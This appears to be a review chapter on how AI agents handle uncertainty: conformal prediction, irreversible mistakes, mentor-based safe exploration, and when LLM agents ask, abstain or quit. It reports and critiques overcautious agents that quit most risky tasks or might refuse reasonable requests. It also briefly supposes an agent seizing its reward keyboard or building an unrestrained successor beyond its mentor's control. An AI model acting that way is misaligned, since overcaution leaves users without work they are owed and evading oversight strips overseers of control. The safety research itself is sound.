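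*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the same scheme to several agents that share a space and predict one another's movements. It still requires a safe setting, and each agent still only learns whether a prediction was right after acting on it.

### KnowNo and its successors

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, to which the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here". An option enters the prediction set if the model gives it a high enough probability. The robot acts if the set holds one option and asks a person to choose if it holds more. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, its set should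 include both, and it should ask which to use.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the right one is missing from its set, so coverage translates into a success rate. In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct step. If that probability meets the cut-off, the probabilities of all the other correct steps do too, so the robot can apply the same cut-off one step at a time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that calibrating each step separately would not achieve this because it ignores the dependence between steps.

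In office kitchen tests with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of tasks. A simpler method with the same success rate asked for help in 81%. Without help, the robot chose correctly only 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

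The guarantee covered the plan but not its execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. It also held only if the text given to the model described the objects correctly, the helper was reliable, and new tasks came from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model may be so confident in a wrong option that the set contains nothing else, and the robot then won't ask for help.

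Later systems kept the method and changed what it guarantees. The chatbot in *Conf-Gen* (2026) asks clarifying questions until, with a chosen probability, the user's question is no longer ambiguous. A higher probability requires more questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) has a model give one answer or none, and controls the error rate among the answers it gives. A user may care more about that rate than about an average that includes the abstentions, just as a passenger cares how often the car is right when it doesn't brake.

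Robot researchers have also used conformal prediction to set the threshold at which a monitor reports that a robot is failing. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate these thresholds under the original conditions, and it studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make the monitor more robust when conditions change. The altered scenes may prepare a robot for similar changes, but the developer has to think of those changes in advance.

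## Irreversible mistakes and learning in an unknown environment

Lekeufack and colleagues' scheme makes a car more cautious after each collision, which helps only if the car can still drive. A robot that falls down a stairwell, or a language-model agent that deletes the only copy of a database, can't make up for the mistake by performing well afterwards. Researchers who study such mistakes usually work with rewards instead of losses, and judge an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy or a trusted one.

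### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to a high reward at every later step and the other to a low one. The agent cannot tell from its observations which is which, and it cannot undo either action.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two mirrored worlds to show that no algorithm can succeed in both. In the first, action *a* pays 1 at every step, and action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state that pays 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds before its first move, so it picks *a* with the same probability *p* in both. It falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second.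 Over *T* steps, its expected regret in the worse of the two worlds is therefore at least

$$T\max(p,\,1-p) \ge \frac{T}{2}$$

The earlier argument about two worlds with the same past applies here too, but the result is worse because the agent can correct its estimate only by falling into the trap. A third action that does nothing would let the agent avoid Hell, but always choosing it would also keep the agent from reaching Heaven.

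Most of learning theory assumes away irreversible mistakes. Some researchers assume that the agent can always return to an earlier state, and others reset it after each attempt. A third group compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent permanently stuck in the worst state gets a perfect score. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees by this measure eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

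An agent could try to take only actions that it can undo. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a "reversibility shield" for robots that learn without resets. A learned critic estimates the chance of getting back to the starting states after an action, giving less weight to slower returns. The shield overrides the robot when this estimate is too low. But the critic learns from an oracle that labels the states with no way back. Unfamiliar situations don't come with these labels, so the critic has to extrapolate like any other risk estimator.

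### When ignorance is a reason to explore

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 each time. An untried action gives a reward of either 1 every time, with a probability of 10%, or 0 every time. If the agent can switch back, trying the new action loses at most 0.5 and could gain 500, for an average gain of about 50. If the first trial commits the agent for good, it either gains or loses 500, for an average loss of 400. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.1% when the agent can switch back, but only if it is above 50% when the agent can't.

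Many algorithms designed for settings with reversible errors are *optimistic*, meaning that they treat an untried action as though it might be the best one. If errors are permanent, not knowing what an action will do is a reason to be cautious about trying it.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that insisting on finding the best policy is dangerous. They study agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from its current position. Such an agent has to try everything.

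1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only 12 times, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Another computable world is identical to the real one until the 13th attempt, after which every reward is the maximum, forever.
3. The agent never makes the 13th attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.
4. In the second world it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

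The agent must therefore keep repeating every computable plan forever, provided the opportunity keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer reach anything that would destroy it. Their proof assumes that the real world does not offer near-maximal rewards indefinitely, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring.

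The theorem is a better argument against this standard of optimality than against exploration in general. Few designers need an agent that does well in every computable world, including absurd ones. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the second action raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever pay falls to about 1%. The agent then does best never to try that action again, so it will not find out if the action does start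 to pay.

### Borrowing knowledge from a mentor

The agent has to get the missing information from an outside source, and its designers may be unable to write it all down in advance. The agent can instead ask a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, to choose an action. In the Heaven or Hell problem, asking a mentor who knows the answer once is enough.

Kosoy proved that this can work when the world has finitely many states and the agent considers finitely many hypotheses about it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent lets the mentor choose. With a planning horizon of *T* steps, regret grows roughly as *T*<sup>3/4</sup> and the number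 of questions to the mentor as *T*<sup>1/4</sup>. The mentor must never enter a trap but needs to take the best action only occasionally, so the agent can perform much better than its mentor.

Real environments rarely present exactly the same state twice, which makes a finite list of states a serious restriction. Three later designs remove it.

### The pessimist

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that holds a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter β sets how pessimistic the agent is.

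1. It keeps the most probable world-models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. It scores each plan by its expected reward in the worst of these models, and selects the plan with the highest score.
3. If even that plan scores 0, it asks the mentor.
4. Otherwise, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn. It asks if this exceeds the plan's score by more than a random margin.

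The first three steps are the maxmin rule with an exception. The last step makes the agent learn from the mentor when the mentor might know something better. Suppose a car has stopped in front of a fallen power line and has three models of its situation.

| World-model | Probability | Value of driving over the line | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is dead | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The line is live | 26% | 0 | 0.5 |
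| The line is live and a fire is spreading towards the car | 4% | 0 | 0 |

With β at 60%, the car considers only the first model and prefers to drive. At 95%, it considers the first two and prefers to wait. At 97%, it considers all three and every option scores 0, so it asks.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event *E*, such as a particular kind of disaster, that a program of limited running time and memory could recognise from the history of actions and observations. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

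$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

Here *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The number *c<sub>E</sub>* compares *w* with the probability of a "doomed twin", a model that matches the true world until *E* happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

The proof depends on that twin, which predicts everything as well as the true model does until *E* happens, so no observation before then can count against it. If β is high enough, the twin always remains among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause *E* then scores 0, so the agent either picks another plan or asks. This works even if nobody has told the agent what *E* is or that it would be bad.

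The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1% and the twin is a thousand times less probable than the true model, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which would raise the probability of the true model. If that probability rose to nearly 100%, a β of 99.999% would be enough.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

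These results describe the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to get there. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), Cohen admitted that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in a comment, wrote that such an agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. For any fixed β below 100%, the theorem rules out constant deferral that lasts forever, but it allows constant deferral for longer than anyone would run the agent.

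Cohen suspects that much less pessimism would prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards: they depend either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximiser might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both explanations seriously scores that plan by the first, under which it fails. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation, not as a proven result.

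### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that is cautious even though it simply maximises expected reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards between 0 and 1, any change could gain it little but lose it a lot. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

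If the agent sees a probability *q* of receiving −*L* forever, and otherwise expects at most 1, its predicted value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,q$$

With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough for the agent to bring in the mentor. Doubling *L* roughly halves the chance of disaster that the agent will tolerate.

The agent needs a way to recognize new situations, and its prior provides one through *stopping complexity*. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at that moment, and not before. "Stop the first time a power line lies across the road" is a short instruction, so that moment has low complexity and counts as novel. An ordinary moment on an ordinary road may need an instruction like "stop at step 8,341,907", which takes more bits.

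The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones higher probability. For every short stopping program, the prior includes a fairly probable world in which rewards drop to −*L* as soon as that program halts. Earlier observations can't rule this world out, because it behaves normally until the program halts. So at a moment with low stopping complexity, the predicted value falls and the mentor takes over. The same reasoning applies to any action that would complete a novel event.

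From this, Ebtekar and Cohen derive a safety guarantee. Write *K*(*E*) for the length of the shortest program that recognises event *E*, and *C* for a constant that does not depend on *E*. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the agent never causes *E* while maximising its own expected reward unless a mentor has already caused it. The restriction loosens with precedent. If *L* is 1,000 times this minimum, for example, their formula rules the agent out as the cause of the first 36 occurrences. After that, it may act on its own.

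The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, less and less often but for longer stretches. The second theorem shows that over *T* steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rate for the pessimistic agent, and their safety bound, unlike the new one, depended on the probability of the true world-model.

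The mentor takes over less and less often, but this can still be very often. In the schedule used for the proof, the agent starts a mentored stretch at step *t* with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, and the stretch lasts ln *t*/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. Ebtekar and Cohen chose the schedule to make the proof work, so a practical version might need less help.

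Strong safety also raises the number of emergency handovers the theorem allows. Their expected number over the agent's whole lifetime is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where *w* is again the initial probability of the true environment. With *L* = 999, γ = 0.99 and *w* = 2<sup>−100</sup>, the limit is about seven million. But protection against an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an *L* of at least 2<sup>100</sup>, even if *C* is 0, and the limit rises to about 10<sup>34</sup>. The actual number may be far lower, but at that level the theorem no longer assures anyone that the agent will become independent.

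### Asking when a state is far from past ones

Plaut and colleagues measure novelty by distance, representing each state as a point in *n*-dimensional space. They assume *local generalisation*, which extends the earlier limit on how fast risk changes with distance to cover copying the mentor's choices. Copying what the mentor did in a state at distance *d* adds at most *Kd* to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant *K*. The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the nearest past state in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If that state is more than ε away, it asks again and does what the mentor does. It also asks at random moments to improve its predictions.

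An agent that runs a small, constant risk of an accident at every step will eventually have one. If the risk is 0.1% per step, its chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely is about one in 22,000. The total risk therefore has to shrink towards 0 as the agent runs for longer, which is a stronger requirement than a low average risk. Plaut and colleagues meet this requirement with three *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The figures below are for a one-dimensional state and a million steps, and leave out constants and logarithms.

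1. They start from a standard algorithm that learns the correct action after every step and makes few mistakes. If it learns the correct action only at about 31,600 random steps, the number of mistakes rises by a factor of about 32.
2. They add the distance check with ε = 0.001. Each mistake now copies what the mentor did in a very similar state, so it adds a risk of at most 0.001*K*. The 32 mistakes together add at most 0.032*K*.
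3. They let actions have lasting effects. Each small error slightly changes which states the agent is likely to reach later. The total change is at most 0.032*K*, and it can affect the reward at each of the million steps, so the total regret is at most about 32,000*K*.

In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\,(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

The exponent is always below 1, so both grow more slowly than time. As *T* increases, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks falls to 0. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has very high regret.

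Similarity between states is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) divides a line into many short sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently. A wrong action adds only a tiny risk, and none at the borders between sections, so local generalisation holds. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and *K* = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 50,000, while the mentor's is 100%. The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class simple enough to learn.

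### A safe mentor, within reach

All three designs depend on a mentor who is available at every step. Their guarantees are of performance close to or above the mentor's, which offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people may do better to avoid high-stakes applications that lack a reliable mentor.

However, the mentor does not have to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter argue that a person might fail to notice that a long sequence of actions leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. This makes a mentor who chooses actions safer to rely on than a supervisor who only vetoes them.

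The argument is weaker when the mentor takes over halfway. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of what other policies did before. A driver who would never have entered a flooded tunnel may not know how to get a car out of one. They also warn that the agent could build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop. And a fallen power line may be as new to the mentor as it is to the car. (Slow or inattentive helpers raise practical problems of their own.)

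### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

The pessimist's guarantee requires the agent's models to include both the true world and an otherwise identical world that ends in disaster. Cohen and Hutter can assume this fairly easily because they allow a class as large as all computable worlds. A practical agent might have only five neural networks. If none of them predicts that driving over a power line could be dangerous, even the most pessimistic prediction is reassuring, and raising β does not help.

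Plaut and colleagues' method has the advantage of not requiring probabilities over world-models, but it must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. A person's driving may not belong to any class that is both known and simple.

The designs that rely on rich hypothesis classes also can't be run as defined. The pessimist is practical only with very simple classes, and no computer can carry out the Golden Handcuffs agent's calculation. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model which fits the past but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate their prior. Neither proof covers such an approximation, and the agent gets no warning if the search misses the relevant disaster.

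### Distance or complexity?

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalisation with the example of a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3.1 mm probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3 mm. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need the correct distances between cases under that description. They acknowledge that this requirement amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. For example, the distance check would fail on black ice that looks like a wet road.

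Stopping complexity doesn't require similar states to have similar risks. A single unusual detail can make a moment novel if a short program can pick it out. But if the agent's sensors record no difference between ice and water, no program that reads the agent's history can tell them apart.

Complexity also causes false alarms. "Stop at step 1,000,000" is a shorter instruction than "stop at step 1,483,207", so the round number counts as more novel even if nothing unusual happens at that step. More importantly, the Golden Handcuffs agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If an excellent result requires a simple kind of event that no mentor can bring about, a large enough *L* also prevents the agent from achieving that result.

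### The price of dimension

An agent that decides when to ask based on distance must ask many more times when a state takes many numbers to describe. To halve the spacing between known points, it needs twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> times as many in *n* dimensions. The table uses the formula of Plaut and colleagues, again without constants and logarithms.

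| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps at which the agent asks | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| 2 | 10% | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 10 | 53% | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 100 | 93% | 10<sup>202</sup> |

A camera image has many thousands of dimensions, although far fewer may matter for the decision. These figures come from an upper bound, so a particular agent could do better, but Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large.

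Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which an agent can recover from every error, so irreversibility does not explain why the exponent is so high. In both cases, the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded examples, collected before the agent starts to act, would make many of the questions to the mentor unnecessary. They would also like agents to learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as a person becomes more careful after food poisoning, but their model does not yet allow this.

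## Asking for help, stopping and other fallback actions

The theorems about mentors assume a helper who can take over at any step without delay. Real helpers need time to answer, sometimes answer wrongly, and may have many other agents to look after. An agent therefore has to weigh what it would gain from an answer against what it would lose by asking. It may also have other *fallback actions*, or alternatives to its planned action, such as checking a database or stopping. Acting on uncertainty estimates makes sense only if at least one fallback is safer than going ahead.

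### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the car approaching an object that is either a bag or something solid can also ask a remote operator, who knows which it is. Slowing down and waiting for the answer adds a loss of 0.5. The car then continues if the object is a bag and brakes, for a loss of 2, if it is solid. If *p* is the probability that the object is solid, asking has an expected loss of

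$$0.5 + 2p$$

Continuing has an expected loss of 100*p*, so asking is better if *p* is above 0.5/98, or about 0.5%. Braking has a loss of 2, so asking is better if *p* is below 75%.

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer would reduce the expected loss, before counting the loss from getting that answer. Here it equals the value of a perfect second look, which was at most 1.96. The car should ask whenever this value is above 0.5.

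Having an operator makes the car less dependent on accurate estimates. If the car estimates a 1% chance when the true chance is 10%, it continues at an expected loss of 10 when it has no operator, but asks when it has one, which lowers the expected loss to 0.7. The car asks at any estimate between 0.5% and 75%, so the estimate can be far off without changing what the car does. But a car that estimates 0.1% drives on without asking, however good the operator is.

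Informative forecasts also save the operator work. With the earlier forecaster that singled out 100 doubtful objects among 1,000, the car now asks about only those 100, and its expected total loss falls from 290 to 158. With the forecaster that always outputs 1%, the car asks about all 1,000 objects, and its expected total loss is 520.

Asking for help is worthwhile in fewer cases when the operator is slow or fallible. In the table, a slow operator increases the waiting loss to 1.5, and a fallible one gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

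| Operator | Expected loss from asking | Asking is best if *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and always right | 0.5 + 2*p* | 0.5% and 75% |
| Slow but always right | 1.5 + 2*p* | 1.5% and 25% |
| Quick but fallible | 0.6 + 6.8*p* | 0.6% and 21% |
| Slow and fallible | 1.6 + 6.8*p* | 1.7% and 6% |

The operator's mistakes mainly lower the upper limit, because when the object is probably solid, braking is better than risking that the operator mistakes it for a bag. If waiting has a loss of 1.96 or more, the car should never ask the operator.

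### Who has the answer?

A language-model agent can seek help from several sources, which are useful for different things. Suppose a traveller asks it to book "a later flight".

| Fallback | What it can resolve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the request | What the user wants | Does "later" mean later that day or later that week? |
| Check the world | Facts that the agent can look up | Does the evening flight have a free seat? |
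| Hand over | A task beyond the agent's ability | A person works out a complicated refund |
| Stop | Nothing, but it prevents further actions | The old booking stays as it is |

Language models are poor at identifying why they cannot answer a question. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, gave six models 650 questions that the models could not answer directly. Some questions were ambiguous, some lacked a necessary document, and some were too hard for the model. The models had to choose between asking the user, searching for documents and reasoning step by step. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Always asking the user would have been right 38% of the time. Llama 3 70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of those with a missing document, because it classified almost every question as ambiguous.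 In one example, a model asked to find a yoga class in New York, but given only a document about London, might ask whether the user meant London instead of searching for another document.

An agent can estimate where the missing information is instead of being asked to name it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called PROUR.

1. A language model proposes several interpretations of what the user wants.
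2. For each interpretation, it estimates the probability of each possible next action.
3. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user.
4. If they lead to much the same forecast but the next action is still uncertain, the agent checks the facts with tools that cannot change anything.
5. Otherwise it acts.

The calculation splits entropy in the same way, but uses interpretations instead of candidate models. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely. If the agent would certainly pick one flight under the first and a different flight under the second, all of the uncertainty (one bit) comes from disagreement between the interpretations, and only the user can settle it. If the agent would be equally likely to pick either flight under both interpretations, there is no disagreement, and asking the user what "later" means would not help. Li and colleagues call the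 disagreement aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. This reverses the usual labels, but they use them only to mark where the information is.

The remainder can also be high because two actions would work equally well, or because the model isn't capable of doing the task. Checking more facts won't help in either case, and PROUR has no way to hand over the decision.

Tests of the system used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 19,022 recorded events from that benchmark, 89% of the missing information concerned the world and 11% concerned the user's wishes.

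| | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback system | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only asks the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only checks the world | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A model picks the fallback from a prompt | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The best earlier method tested solved 23.6% of tasks. Choosing the source clearly helped, but the uncertainty calculation accounts for only part of the gain. A model that picked a fallback without this calculation came within 2.4 percentage points of the full system, a difference of a handful of tasks. Training the small model that writes PROUR's questions mattered more, as replacing it with an untrained copy lowered the average to 22.5%. With a stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system raised success from 37%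 to 48%, so the benefit isn't limited to weak agents.

The agent's success rate rose to 29.4% when it could run the uncertainty calculation up to 16 times per task, but fell slightly with higher limits. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra questions added redundant information.

### Asking too much and too little

Many developers can reach a model only through a company's interface, which may not reveal the model's probabilities. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompts the agent to write down its confidence in the next action and a separate score for how incomplete the request is, from 0 (complete) to 1 (lacking critical details). The two are separate because a single confidence score would not distinguish a hard task from a vague one. The agent must ask for clarification when the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher.

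Matsnev tested five models on an online shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the requests. One household request became "put a mug somewhere". The measure was the *F1 score*, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of vague requests that prompted a question. In the household, agents that split the uncertainty had an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for agents that stated a single confidence score and 0.50 for agents that could also see their own earlier scores.

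This improvement is less impressive than it looks because half the requests were vague, so an agent that asked about every request would score about 0.67. In the shop, the split method averaged only 0.46. The agents did show some ability to tell vague requests from clear ones in the household, where they classified 68% correctly, compared with 50% for always asking. In the shop they classified 49% correctly.

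Agents also solved slightly fewer tasks when they had more uncertainty to report. Across Matsnev's five test sets, average success fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with the split. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and found that some agents spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Every method produced overconfident scores, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 has no reliable meaning.

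Robots controlled by vision-language models, which take both images and text, have the opposite problem of rarely asking. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) created 6,069 instructions that a robot should refuse or question, based on 1,250 photographs of robot workspaces. Some mentioned an object that wasn't there, some could refer to several objects, and others were impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

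The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for planning robot actions, held back on 16.5%. On average, the models held back in 41% of cases where the object was missing but in only 2.6% of cases where several objects fitted the description, when they usually picked one. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made it hold back less often, perhaps because it found more ways to make an impossible plan look workable.

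This seems to contradict the results from Liu and colleagues, whose models attributed almost every difficulty to the user's request. But those models had to choose a kind of help, while the robot planners could act without asking for any. A model may readily attribute a difficulty to the request when it has to explain it, yet rarely detect the difficulty without being prompted.

Yeke and colleagues fixed much of this problem by telling the models that they could abstain and giving them examples. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, the robot planner's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. But a robot that refused every instruction would score 100%, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the new prompts also made the models refuse reasonable requests. Its scoring also treats some plans to search for a missing object as failures, although searching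 is often a sensible way for a robot to check its surroundings.

### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest fallback in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They ran 12 language-model configurations through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, and the researchers set up the simulator to make mistakes likely. In one task, a user asked to give "Alice Smith" access for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

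Each agent worked under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the first and third prompts.

| | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under the third prompt |
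|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 2% |

On average, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning the option raised safety by only 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act" that agents overcome only if someone tells them when to stop.

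The small drop in helpfulness needs to be interpreted cautiously. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting sacrificed little. All the tasks were also risky by design, so the experiment does not show how often the same agents would abandon a routine task. An agent that followed the instruction to rule out every negative consequence literally could hardly send an email. GPT-5 evidently did not take it literally, since it quit only 12% of the tasks. Its safety still improved, which suggests that the prompt also made it more careful when it continued.

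None of these agents calculated a probability or compared it with a threshold. For tasks like these, a clear rule about when to stop may bring much of the benefit designers hope to get from uncertainty estimates. But quitting is safe only if the situation can be left as it is. For example, an agent that quits after cancelling a traveller's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the traveller worse off.

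### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where cars take turns, but sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation first. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by Waymo, reports that the robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut also caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog left cars waiting and added to congestion.

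The cars coped well at first. Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, later told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By then, more cars were reaching dark junctions and asking for help.

Operators can quickly be overloaded when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 operators, who each answer one request a minute. If each car asks once per hour of driving, about 17 requests arrive each minute, well below the 40 that the operators can answer. If a power cut raises this to four requests per hour of driving, about 67 arrive each minute and a queue grows. It stops growing when 400 cars are standing still waiting for help, because the 600 still driving send only 40 requests a minute. Each car that asks for help then waits ten minutes for an answer.

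An expected loss of 0.5 from asking is based on an operator being free, which is usually true when only one car meets something odd. If every car in a city meets the same novelty, they will all ask at the same time because they run the same software, and an operator team large enough for an average day will be too small.

Stopping also did more harm because so many cars did it. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car separately.

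Emergency services also had trouble reaching a human. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The full scale of the stoppage is unclear. At a state regulator's conference in January 2026, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company gave no count of stalled cars.

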